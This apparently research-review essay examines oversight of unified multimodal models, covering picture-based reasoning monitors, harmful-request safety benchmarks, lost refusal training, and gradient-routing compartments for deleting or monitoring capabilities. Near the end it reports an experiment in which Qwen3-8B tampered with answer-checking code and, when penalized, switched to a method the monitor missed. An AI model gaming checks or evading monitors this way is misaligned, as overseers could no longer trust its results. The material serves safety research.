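*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pictures influenced the answers of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model could request a change to a picture, such as highlighting an object, and a separate program made the change and returned the result. In some runs the researchers substituted a plausible but wrong picture. This lowered average accuracy by more than ten percentage points on questions about three-dimensional scenes, so the models were relying on the pictures there. But on geometry problems, GPT-5.5's score rose from 46% to 55% with the wrong pictures.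 An overseer would therefore have to run this test on each type of task before trusting the pictures as a record of the model's reasoning. The results might also differ for pictures that a model generates itself.

A picture that influences the answer can still be hard to monitor. Its important content might be in details that people overlook, just as a planner's ordinary words could acquire a second meaning through joint training. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about written reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In one of their tests on security flaws, a monitor given the correct answer for reference did no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

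Developers also have reason to remove the pictures, because they take time to generate. *Oddin* (2026) replaces the intermediate images of a later SenseNova model with short blocks of vectors, and *LatentUM* (2026) likewise reasons about images in an internal format. If such methods work as well as drawing, overseers will no longer have intermediate images to inspect.

The same thing can happen to written reasoning. BAGEL's score on drawing facts it had learned in text rose from 6% to 44% when it first wrote out its reasoning, which a monitor could read. But *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* also describes a way to train BAGEL to do without this step. On a separate test, the model had to solve a simple sum and draw that number of objects. The researchers deleted the written reasoning from its successful attempts and trained the model on what remained. Its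 success rate without written reasoning rose from 7% to 29%, and a monitor of those attempts would see only the request and the finished picture.

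## Whether unified models are less safe than specialized ones

If a monitor can see only the request and the finished image, it matters a great deal whether the model itself refuses harmful requests. Two 2026 benchmarks, Uni-SafeBench and UniSAFE, found that unified models often fail to refuse them. Uni-SafeBench's tables suggest that missing safety training explains most of the gap between unified and specialized models, although the paper links the gap to unification itself, which would make reduced safety another drawback of merging.

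### Sixteen models and 2,939 harmful requests

Uni-SafeBench (Peng et al.) tests 16 models with harmful requests across seven tasks. In four of the tasks, the model answers a question about a picture, and the harm lies in the picture, in the question, in both, or only in the combination of the two. The other three ask for harmful text, a harmful picture, or a harmful change to a photograph. Most of the models can't do all seven tasks, so the benchmark tests each one only on the tasks it supports.

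A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged every answer twice. One judgment took account of the user's request, because advice such as "Disconnect the red wire" is harmless by itself but dangerous if the photograph shows high-voltage equipment. The other considered the answer alone, to catch content such as gore that is unacceptable whatever the request. An answer counted as safe only if it passed both, and human annotators agreed with about 94% of the judgments of each kind. Context mattered most for edited photographs. The judge rated 45.4% of the edits by Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-image unsafe when given the request, but only 20.3% when given the picture alone.

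| Model | Type | Marked as safety-trained | Tasks | Explicit refusals | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Adapter | Yes | 5 | 15.26% | 92.63% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | Adapter | Yes | 5 | 38.15% | 84.48% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Base | Adapter | No | 5 | 25.95% | 61.59% |
| Chameleon | Unified, open | Yes | 5 | 82.67% | 99.31% |
| Janus-Pro | Unified, open | No | 6 | 17.12% | 57.45% |
| BAGEL | Unified, open | No | 7 | 7.32% | 53.11% |
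| Emu3 | Unified, open | No | 6 | 1.66% | 38.75% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-image | Unified, commercial | Not stated | 7 | 46.78% | 87.17% |

Apart from Chameleon, none of the nine open unified models gave safe answers more than 69% of the time. Chameleon, one of the most thoroughly merged models, had the highest score in the whole benchmark. It is also the only open unified model that Peng and colleagues mark as safety-trained.

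Peng and colleagues discount Chameleon's refusal score because they think the model refuses indiscriminately. Its refusal of 82.67% of the benchmark's requests isn't evidence of this, because all of them were harmful. They cite its accuracy of only 24.5% on MMBench, the general test of image understanding, but Chameleon could have refused those questions or simply answered them badly. The refusal score also covers only written answers, because Chameleon's image generation was unavailable. It shows that a merged network can learn to refuse, but not that it can do so and remain useful.

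Gemini's score is better evidence on that point because Gemini got 86.5% on MMBench. But Gemini is a commercial product, so its score may reflect filters outside the network.

### The first token of a reply

A refusal usually opens with a recognizable word such as "Sorry", so the probabilities a model assigns to possible first tokens indicate how likely it is to refuse. Peng and colleagues used 630 text-only harmful requests to compare these probabilities in Qwen2.5-7B, a safety-trained language model, and in Tar-7B and BAGEL, two unified models built from it.

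The total probability of a refusal opening was 0.942 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.173 in Tar-7B and about 0.00002 in BAGEL. The researchers also measured entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. It was 0.097 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.537 in Tar-7B and 2.880 in BAGEL. Qwen2.5-7B therefore put nearly all the probability on one opening, while BAGEL's most likely token had a probability of only 0.287.

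This matches a change in behavior. On the same kind of request, 98.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were safe, compared with 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for BAGEL. The requests included no pictures, so misreading a picture can't explain the difference. The first token is only a rough guide to behavior, though. The judge classed just 27.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as explicit refusals, far fewer than the first-token figure of 0.942 would suggest, and about half of BAGEL's answers were safe although it almost never opened with a refusal.

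The test shows that these models lost much of the safety training their language model had received, but not that merging caused the loss. Peng and colleagues use "unification" for everything that happens between the language model and the finished unified model, including new training data and objectives as well as changes to the architecture. They write in an appendix that the term doesn't single out one cause. They also cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning an ordinary vision-language model, which can't generate images, makes it lose its safety training.

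BAGEL has separate parameters for generating images, yet it lost more safety than Tar-7B, which decodes text and images together. One would expect the opposite if merging were the main cause. Show-o2, another unified model built from Qwen2.5-7B, kept a score of 89.4%. Tar sometimes produced image tokens in the middle of a written answer, which suggests the two kinds of output can interfere with each other, but Peng and colleagues don't show that this made its answers less safe.

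### The same language model with and without drawing

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) explains that developers have to train language models to refuse, using unsafe requests, and that multimodal models mostly inherit this behavior from their language model. Developers add little safety training at the multimodal stage because harmful examples with pictures are much harder to collect than harmful text. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that current unified models generally received no further safety training after unification. The specialized models that beat them by the widest margins did have safety training.

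A fair comparison needs a specialized model without safety training. The closest match in the benchmark is DeepSeek-VL-Base, an adapter model with the same language backbone as Janus-Pro, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base. Peng and colleagues mark neither model as safety-trained. DeepSeek-VL-Base scores 61.59% overall and Janus-Pro scores 57.45%, but Janus-Pro's score includes a sixth task, drawing harmful pictures. The table gives the share of safe answers on the five tasks that both models support, with totals weighted by the number of requests in each task.

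| Where the harm lies | DeepSeek-VL-Base | Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for text | 64.8% | 63.5% | 97.8% |
| Picture and question | 68.1% | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Picture only | 33.4% | 32.3% | 83.3% |
| Question only | 61.0% | 46.0% | 66.7% |
| Combination only | 88.5% | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| All five tasks | 61.6% | 56.0% | 84.5% |

As evidence that unification makes models less safe, Peng and colleagues compare Janus-Pro's score of 63.5% on harmful text requests with DeepSeek-VL-Chat's 97.8%. But DeepSeek-VL-Base scored 64.8% on the same requests, so the gap between the two versions of DeepSeek-VL is nearly as large, even though neither can generate images.

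Janus-Pro scores 5.6 points lower than DeepSeek-VL-Base over all five tasks. With 2,320 requests, the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, and about half of it comes from harmful questions about harmless pictures. Adding image generation may have caused the gap, but so may other differences in how DeepSeek trained the two models. The gap may also reflect ability, since DeepSeek-VL-Base scored only 49.0% on MMBench, compared with 66.7% for Janus-Pro, and a model that can't follow a harmful request will often give a safe answer by accident.

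The gap between the base and chat versions of DeepSeek-VL is about four times as large, at 22.9 points. Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so safety training may not account for the whole gap. Still, on this evidence, how developers trained a model matters much more for safety than whether it can generate images.

One of the weaknesses that Peng and colleagues find in unified models has the same explanation. Most of these models responded more safely when both the picture and the question were harmful than when only the picture was, as if only harmful words triggered a refusal. Janus-Pro, for example, scored 63.1% when both were harmful and 32.3% when only the picture was. But DeepSeek-VL-Base has the same weakness, and it has disappeared in DeepSeek-VL-Chat.

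Some of the missing refusals may also be recoverable without retraining. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* describes a method that finds the direction in a model's internal vectors associated with refusing harmful text, then strengthens it when the input includes images or video. On one test with harmful videos, this raised Qwen3-VL's refusals by 59.4%. The model apparently still had the ability to refuse, but the videos had not triggered it. Harmless images and videos can also point along the refusal direction, so a careless version of the method would make the model refuse safe requests too.

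### Why open models never refused to draw

Peng and colleagues found that the open unified models refused some harmful requests for text but none for pictures. They attribute this to a generation pipeline that is separate from the part of the model that can refuse. In many open models, drawing is a separate mode that the surrounding software selects in advance, so the reply begins as a picture and the model cannot write "I can't help with that".

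The figure of exactly zero may have missed refusals to draw. According to the instructions that Peng and colleagues published, the judge could label a written answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, but could label a picture only as safe or unsafe. But UniSAFE independently supports the finding. Lee and colleagues looked for refusals and error messages in the open models they tested and saw no sign of a working safety filter in any of them.

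Here the safeguard is missing because language processing and image generation are separate. The part of the network that processes language might recognize that a request is harmful, but it doesn't control whether image generation starts. Merging the two more closely could fix this. Janus-Pro handles text and images as one sequence of tokens, so it can answer an image request with either text or an image. In the safety case study in *Modal Aphasia*, it learned to refuse unsafe image requests in writing, but it generally didn't refuse when a request used a rare expression.

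A pipeline of separate models can have the same safeguard. In Visual ChatGPT, the language model decides whether to call the image generator, so it can decline. The safeguard depends on whether the component that can refuse also controls the start of generation. A developer can get this right or wrong with either architecture. An overseer can check it by asking for a harmful picture in the ordinary way and seeing whether the model ever answers in words.

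The open models don't refuse requests for pictures, so their safety scores for pictures don't reflect caution. Emu3 gave safe answers to only 17.3% of harmful requests for text, but 70.8% of its pictures counted as safe. Some of those pictures probably failed to show what the user asked for. Peng and colleagues raise this possibility for BAGEL, which did best on requests that would violate someone's privacy, perhaps because it can't draw recognizable individuals. This kind of safety disappears as models get better at drawing what users ask for.

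Lee and colleagues tested whether a unified model could use its own understanding of images to check its outputs. They asked each model to judge whether its own outputs were unsafe and compared its answers with those of outside judges. Most of the leading models agreed with the judges only around 60% of the time, so self-checking would not yet be a reliable substitute for refusal or for the external checks that commercial developers use.

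### The same harm in several forms

UniSAFE also covers seven tasks, with 6,802 test cases, but it reuses each harmful subject across several tasks. Lee and colleagues started with descriptions of 781 harmful pictures and 1,226 harmful texts. They turned each harmful picture into four requests to produce it: from a description, by editing a photograph, by combining two photographs, and through a series of edits. They turned each harmful text into three requests, with different combinations of words and images. If a model does worse on editing than on drawing from a description, the difference can't come from the choice of subject.

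The study tested 15 models, two of which are truly specialized. Qwen2.5-VL produces only text, and Qwen-Image produces only pictures. Three AI judges rated the outputs, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.962 with those of human annotators. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a harmful output, so lower is better.

| Model | Draw from text | Edit a photograph | Series of edits | Write from text | Write from text and image |
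|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 42.0 |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 | – | – | 50.3 | 36.3 |
| BLIP3-o | 61.6 | – | – | 47.7 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | – | – | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | 53.9 | – | – |

Nearly all models produced harmful outputs more often when asked for images than when asked for text. GPT-5's rates averaged about 30% for images and 8% for text. Most of its text refusals came from the model itself, but all of its image refusals came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request or returned an error. Gemini's image refusals also came only from the system. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety training works less well for images. That is plausible, but the image and text requests came from separate lists, so this comparison lacks the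 control that makes the others convincing.

Among the image tasks, GPT-5 did worst when it had to combine two photographs (34.8%) and Gemini when it had to make a series of edits. In both tasks, each part of a request can look harmless. The open models that could combine photographs seemed safer at it than the commercial ones, with an average rate of harm of 27.6% compared with 39.2%, but Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often didn't understand the instruction. Across four open models, the rate of harmful text also rose with scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions (a correlation of 0.96). Four models is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that a low rate of harm may reflect limited ability rather than good training.

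### Where the two benchmarks disagree

The specialized model Qwen2.5-VL answered Peng and colleagues' requests safely 92.63% of the time, compared with 53.11% for the unified model BAGEL. The two were almost level on Lee and colleagues' three text tasks, where harmful outputs averaged 46.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 47.5% for BAGEL. Janus-Pro, another unified model, did better than Qwen2.5-VL on those tasks, averaging 36.4%.

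The most likely reason is the wording of the requests. Many in Uni-SafeBench are openly harmful, and Qwen2.5-VL has learned to refuse these. Lee and colleagues avoided requests that a simple filter would catch. Safety training on obvious cases helps less with less obvious requests, so a model with that training loses most of its advantage over one without it. If merging itself made models unsafe, BAGEL should have done worse than Qwen2.5-VL on both benchmarks.

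BLIP3-o's developers kept Qwen2.5-VL-7B frozen and trained only the part that generates images. On all three tasks, BLIP3-o's rates of harmful text were within about one percentage point of Qwen2.5-VL's, as one would expect if the parameters that produce the text haven't changed. So adding image generation doesn't have to make a model's text less safe, although training the language model further can. This favors separation, because a developer who leaves the language model unchanged keeps whatever safety training it had and doesn't need to test whether it was lost.

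Separation didn't make image generation safer. Peng and colleagues say that open unified models are less safe than models specialized for generation, but the only specialized generators in their tables produce text. Lee and colleagues included a specialized image generator, Qwen-Image, which produced harmful images from text descriptions more often than any unified model in their study. Qwen-Image may just be better at drawing what users ask for.

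The benchmarks also disagree about BAGEL, which produced fewer unsafe pictures than unsafe texts in Uni-SafeBench but more in UniSAFE. Differences between the judges may explain part of the disagreement. When Peng and colleagues repeated the test with a much larger judge, the share of BAGEL's pictures rated unsafe in context rose from 20.7% to 39.9%, while the share for text barely changed.

The two benchmarks agree on three points that matter more for oversight. Open unified models had no working refusals for images. Commercial unified models were safer than most open ones, so a unified design can be made safer than these open models are. Photo editing is a weak point even for a commercial model, since Gemini produced unsafe results in 45.4% of cases on one benchmark and 51.6% on the other.

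### An experiment that could settle the question

No comparison in either benchmark changes only whether the components are merged. An experiment that did so would start with two copies of one safety-trained language model. Researchers would train one copy to understand and generate images in a single network, and keep the other as a separate component connected to an image encoder and an image generator. Both systems would have the same training examples overall and about the same number of parameters. Researchers would test both, give them the same additional safety training, and test them again.

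| | Before extra safety training | After extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | M₀ | M₁ |
| Separate | S₀ | S₁ |

Each term is the share of answers that are safe. S₀ − M₀ measures how much merging reduces safety when developers do nothing to preserve it, which is roughly the situation of today's open models. S₁ − M₁ measures the reduction that remains when they try to preserve it. If S₁ − M₁ is close to zero, the problem is missing training, and developers can fix it without giving up the merged design. If it stays large, merging reduces safety in a way that ordinary safety training doesn't repair.

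Researchers could measure how much any additional training reduces safety by training a third copy of the language model further on the text examples alone. Without this comparison, they could mistake ordinary forgetting for an effect of merging.

Both systems would also need the same opportunity to refuse. If the separate system's language model can decline before it calls the image generator, the merged model must be able to answer an image request in words. Otherwise the experiment would measure differences in how the software starts image generation. Testing harmless versions of the same requests would show whether a system was safe only because it refused everything, as Peng and colleagues suspect of Chameleon, or because it failed to draw what users wanted. Because two training runs of the same design can turn out differently, researchers would have to train each design several times.

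Much of this is feasible with small open models. *TorchUMM* provides shared code for training and testing 15 unified models under the same conditions, and researchers could add the two safety benchmarks to it. *TorchUMM* also reports that further training meant to improve one ability in a unified model often made others worse, so researchers would have to measure understanding, drawing and editing again after every change they make during safety training.

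## Building separable compartments into one network

Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but the capability to fulfill them stays in its parameters, where someone with a copy of the model may recover it. Developers could instead train a network so that a chosen capability sits in a known set of parameters, or compartment, which they could then monitor or delete. This would give a merged network some of the benefits that Drexler and Luthra expect from separate components. Experiments, mostly on small language models, show that deletion can work, but there is much less evidence that monitoring would.

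### Where to put the boundary

If a model has learned from research papers how to make a virus more infectious, deleting its image encoder would stop it from interpreting a photograph of a laboratory dish, but not from writing out the procedure. LLaVA's language model, for example, learned from text before it was connected to an encoder, so nothing it learned at that stage depends on the encoder. Deleting the encoder would also prevent harmless uses, such as describing a photograph to a blind user.

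Compartments would be more useful if they separated capabilities rather than modalities. For example, one compartment could hold what the model knows about enhancing viruses, whether it uses that knowledge to write, to interpret a diagram or to draw one. The model's general ability to interpret and draw images would stay outside that compartment.

Developers who build compartments into unified models have mostly divided them by modality, to stop one modality from interfering with another. *Rosetta* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with one group of experts for text, another for understanding images and a third for generating them. This separation protected what the model already knew. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 51.6 before it learned to generate images and 49.2 afterward, while a comparison model built like BAGEL ended at 27.1,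 close to the 25 expected from guessing. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) likewise uses a fixed rule to send text and visual tokens through separate branches.

An overseer learns little from these divisions. Activity in Rosetta's text experts shows only that the model is processing text, which was already obvious. Rosetta also has a shared expert that processes every token and learns from all three kinds. Its developers included it so that knowledge could pass between modalities, so deleting the image experts would not remove what the shared expert had learned from images.

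### How gradient routing works

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a way to choose where a network learns something. Developers label some of the training data, such as papers on virology. During training, each label determines which parameters the labeled data can change. After training, the developers delete the parameters reserved for virology.

In ordinary training, the network processes a document, measures its error L, and computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the effect on the error of a small change in each parameter. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing adds a mask m to this step:

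θ ← θ − η · m(label) ⊙ ∇L

Here θ is the list of parameters, η is the step size, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask is usually a list of ones and zeros, and training on that document does not change any parameter whose mask entry is zero.

A toy model with two parameters, r in the general compartment and f in the virology compartment, illustrates the effect. The model's skill at virology is r + f, where 1 is perfect. If the error is L = ½(1 − r − f)² and the learning rate η is 0.5, each training step raises every unmasked parameter by half the remaining shortfall, 1 − r − f. Both parameters start at 0. A labeled virology paper can change only f, while one that the developers failed to label can change both.

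| Event | r | f | Skill at virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled virology paper | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labeled virology paper | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Labeled virology paper | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Unlabeled virology paper | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Developers delete f | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Without the mask, the first paper would have raised both parameters to 0.5, and deleting f would have left half of the skill behind.

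The unlabeled paper illustrates why developers might prefer gradient routing to data filtering, which discards the labeled papers before training. A filtered model would have learned no virology before training on the unlabeled paper, so r would rise from 0 to 0.5. With gradient routing, f already accounts for most of what the paper could teach, so little error remains to change r, which rises to only 0.0625. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It is harder to achieve in practice than in the toy model because real documents about other subjects also teach some virology.

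### Deleting stories and virology

Cloud and colleagues tested whether gradient routing could remove a capability from a language model. They trained a 28-million-parameter model on simple children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers and routed selected words in those stories to them during training. They then deleted these neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

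When the researchers labeled only some of the forest stories, gradient routing removed more than data filtering did, but the model also got worse at other stories. When they labeled all of the forest stories, data filtering held up best against retraining on 64 of them. Gradient routing then did no better than RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal vectors on the unwanted subject, once the researchers adjusted for general damage to the model.

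They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed just 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of the first eight layers, then deleted that part. The deletion raised the model's error by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so at first it harmed general ability at least as much as virology. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on ordinary text, and afterward on two virology examples to see whether the capability returned. The remaining increase in error was 0.182 on hazardous biology and 0.032 on ordinary text, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than before the deletion on the biology texts and 3% less on ordinary text. The lasting harm was therefore greater on biology, but the difference is modest, and two examples are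 a very weak attempt at retraining.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Cloud and colleagues' earlier method masked the signals that pass backward through a few layers, which disturbed learning elsewhere and still let some labeled data change the general parameters. SGTM computes the full gradient and then sets the unwanted entries to zero in every layer, as in the formula above. It also switches off the reserved compartment while the model trains on some of the harmless data, so the rest of the network is trained to work without it.

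In their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. A classifier had labeled articles containing about 3.7% of the text as biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model predicted biology articles only as well as an ordinary model given about 1% of the training computation. A model trained without the biology articles did as well as an ordinary model given about 5%, probably because articles on other subjects still contained some biology.

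SGTM weakened the model on articles about culture, geography and history as much as a cut of about 5% in training computation would. On the neighboring subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science, the equivalent cut was 38%. On these subjects, it was 7% when only the biology articles were filtered out and 67% when the neighboring subjects were filtered out too. SGTM removed more biology than either filter, but it also removed a good deal of medicine and chemistry.

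The researchers then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it. This took 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, about one and a half times as many. Most of the knowledge had gone, according to the relearning test proposed for damaged networks. Some of the model's resistance to relearning may reflect its slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with equally weak filtered models, it was no harder to retrain than the one trained without biology articles.

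Developers may also want to keep the compartment attached for trusted users, such as medical researchers. The version of SGTM that removed biology best was poorly suited to this. Even with the compartment attached, it had learned biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. For a looser version, the equivalent figure was 70% before deletion and 12% afterward.

### Several removable modules in one model

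*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for serving different users from the same model. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject beside the main feed-forward network in every layer. During training, a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. The operator can then switch each module on or off, so four modules give 16 combinations from one training run, whereas data filtering would need a separate model for each combination.

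They tested GRAM on a small model trained on children's stories, with four topics in removable modules. The score is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict the same text equally well, so 0.77 means the model matches an ordinary one 77% of the way through training. The last column gives the score on removed topics after brief retraining on 128 samples from each.

| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then retrained |
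|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters added after training | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM scored 0.77 on a removed topic, close to the 0.78 scored by filtered models, which had seen no stories on that topic. Filtering is the fair comparison because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, so a score of 0.77 does not by itself show that removal failed. The effects of unlearning after training were almost completely reversed.

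Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. They gave it modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as size increased, while general ability stayed close to normal. This trend is encouraging, but they trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

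A simpler method did equally well in the 800-million-parameter test. The researchers trained a model without the sensitive subjects, froze it, and then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. GRAM did better when several modules were active at once, because the adapters interfered with one another. It also did better in a separate test with half of the labels missing, scoring 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters (lower is better). A developer with good labels and few subjects to isolate might not need gradient routing.

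### Experts that specialize on their own

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models like OLMoE, so they already contain separate parts. In the usual design, a router learns which experts to use, and developers don't assign each expert a role. Any specialization emerges from training and may not match a category people care about. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) notes that such experts often specialize in surface features of the text rather than in skills. This would help explain why the expert lesions in OLMoE didn't produce a clear double dissociation.

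DEMix enforces the division instead, by giving each subject its own expert and training that expert only on documents with the matching label. The table above shows that this can work badly when one subject has far less data than the rest. DEMix has no large feed-forward network that all subjects share, so each expert has to learn basic English from its own documents. DEMix also did badly in Cloud and colleagues' test when some labels were missing. The unlabeled forest stories trained the general expert, and the forest expert couldn't learn from them because it was switched off while the model trained on them.

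Branch-Train-MiX starts with copies of one model, trains each copy on a different subject, and merges their feed-forward layers into a single mixture of experts. Each expert starts out as a specialist, but a learned router chooses among them for each token at each layer, so a chemistry question won't necessarily go to the chemistry expert.

*Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (Shi, 2026), a University of Washington dissertation, describes a related design called FlexOlmo. Organizations that don't want to share their data each train an expert to work with the same public model. Anyone running the combined model can include or exclude an expert without retraining. Text from a given field consistently activated the matching expert, though often together with the public one. Adding experts in mathematics and code made FlexOlmo better than a comparable model with 7 billion parameters, so this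 kind of separation need not reduce performance.

FlexOlmo guarantees the removal of an expert trained on one organization's data, but not the removal of a capability. If the public model has learned virology from the web, excluding a hospital's expert won't remove that knowledge. The same dissertation covers a unified model, LLaMaFusion, which adds image understanding and generation to the language model Llama-3. LLaMaFusion uses separate parameters for text and images, apart from a shared attention step. The text parameters stay frozen, so Llama-3 keeps its language ability and any dangerous knowledge it had.

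### Routing as a monitoring signal

Watts and Sokol propose using enforced specialization to monitor a model as well as to remove capabilities. Because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of evidence, they want a signal that a model can't easily suppress while still using the capability being monitored. Cloud and colleagues had briefly suggested that strong activity in a compartment could similarly reveal when a model was using the capability stored there.

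In this design, each token first passes through a general section, the "commander", which contains some experts labeled with skills such as deception or long-term planning. A router then sends the token to a general module or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology and hacking. A final shared section combines the results. A monitor records which labeled parts each token uses.

Watts and Sokol expect combinations of active modules to be the most informative. A student's question about vaccines might activate the virology module alone. If a long task activated it together with the modules for deception and evading detection, the system could switch off the virology module, require permission for further actions or alert a person. A record of active modules would be much easier to read than a vector of thousands of numbers. But it would show only the subject of the model's processing,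 and requests from a vaccine designer and a bioterrorist might both activate the virology and long-term planning modules.

Their paper proposes five experiments but reports no results on small or frontier models. Four would test whether module use reveals a capability when the model writes no reasoning, whether deleting a module removes the skill, how much the design reduces performance, and whether developers could convert an existing model cheaply. The fifth would penalize a model for using a labeled expert and check whether the skill disappears or moves elsewhere.

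The results from SGTM and GRAM support only part of this proposal. If deleting a compartment eliminates a capability, the model can't use that capability without the compartment, so a monitor on the compartment should miss few uses of it. But deletion doesn't show that the compartment is inactive when the model isn't using that capability. GRAM has no router, and any module the operator has switched on helps process every token, whatever the subject. FlexOlmo's routing patterns are closer to what Watts and Sokol need, but they come from ordinary text, not from a model with a reason to hide what it is doing.

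### Leaks, labels and shared skills

A capability can leak into the shared parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and leaving a fifth of the Spanish unlabeled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leak of less than 1%. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But virology would be harder to separate from the rest of biology than Spanish is from English, because the two languages share few words.

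Reducing leaks lowers performance. In their story test, Roland and colleagues varied how often the removable topics could update the shared parameters. The model scored 0.90 on other stories and 0.69 on removed topics when those topics could never update the shared parameters, and 0.97 and 0.89 when they always could. A company would have to choose a setting between these extremes, and even a 5% loss of training efficiency is expensive for a developer of the largest models. Watts and Sokol guess that their own design would have about the same penalty as SGTM, but nobody has measured it.

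Missing labels are less of a problem here than for filtering, at least when they are missing at random, as in the tests with Spanish and with half of GRAM's labels. A real classifier is more likely to consistently miss one kind of document, such as those that discuss a virus in code words. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar blind spot by training Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles in a setting where it could cheat by tampering with the code that checked its answers. The monitor recognized only one of three ways to cheat.

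When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to a method the monitor couldn't detect and used it in about 26% of attempts. In another version, they left the reward unchanged and let flagged attempts update only a removable adapter. After they deleted the adapter, the model almost never cheated, and its puzzle-solving rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. This shows that a developer can use an imperfect monitor without teaching the model to evade it. It doesn't show that the adapter absorbed the undetected methods, because they never became common during this training. Since penalties can teach a model to evade a monitor, Watts and Sokol advise against ever penalizing a model for what their routing monitor reports.

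Ward and colleagues' experiment also suggests that compartments are compatible with later training. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM only after initial training and don't know whether teaching a model to follow instructions would weaken the separation. Ward and colleagues added their compartment during later training and extended a version of the method to a model with 32 billion parameters, but they isolated a tendency to cheat rather than a body of knowledge.

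General skills such as planning are the hardest to separate, because a model uses them for harmless tasks like organizing a holiday as well as for designing a cyberattack. Developers would have trouble deciding which documents to label as planning, and deleting the compartment would damage almost everything the model does. Shilov and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when removing biology also harmed medicine and chemistry. Watts and Sokol accept that strategic skills are harder to isolate fully, which is partly why they would monitor such skills in combination with dangerous subjects. Even then, a model might assemble a dangerous capability from harmless parts, such as general chemistry and planning, without using any specialist module. Someone could also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering.

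### No test on a unified multimodal model

A search found no experiment that used gradient routing, SGTM or GRAM to isolate a capability in a unified multimodal model. The closest work is *MOSAIC* (Chowdhury, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small classifier that performs four tasks on recordings of everyday Japanese conversation. Each modality has its own attention heads and feed-forward parameters, and each task updates a modality's parameters in proportion to how much the task relies on that modality. The classifier's average score was 7.4 points higher than that of a model that mixed the modalities, and its backbone had 72% fewer parameters. This shows that developers can route gradients in a multimodal network without losing performance. But the classifier doesn't generate text or images, and its compartments are divided by modality rather than by capability.

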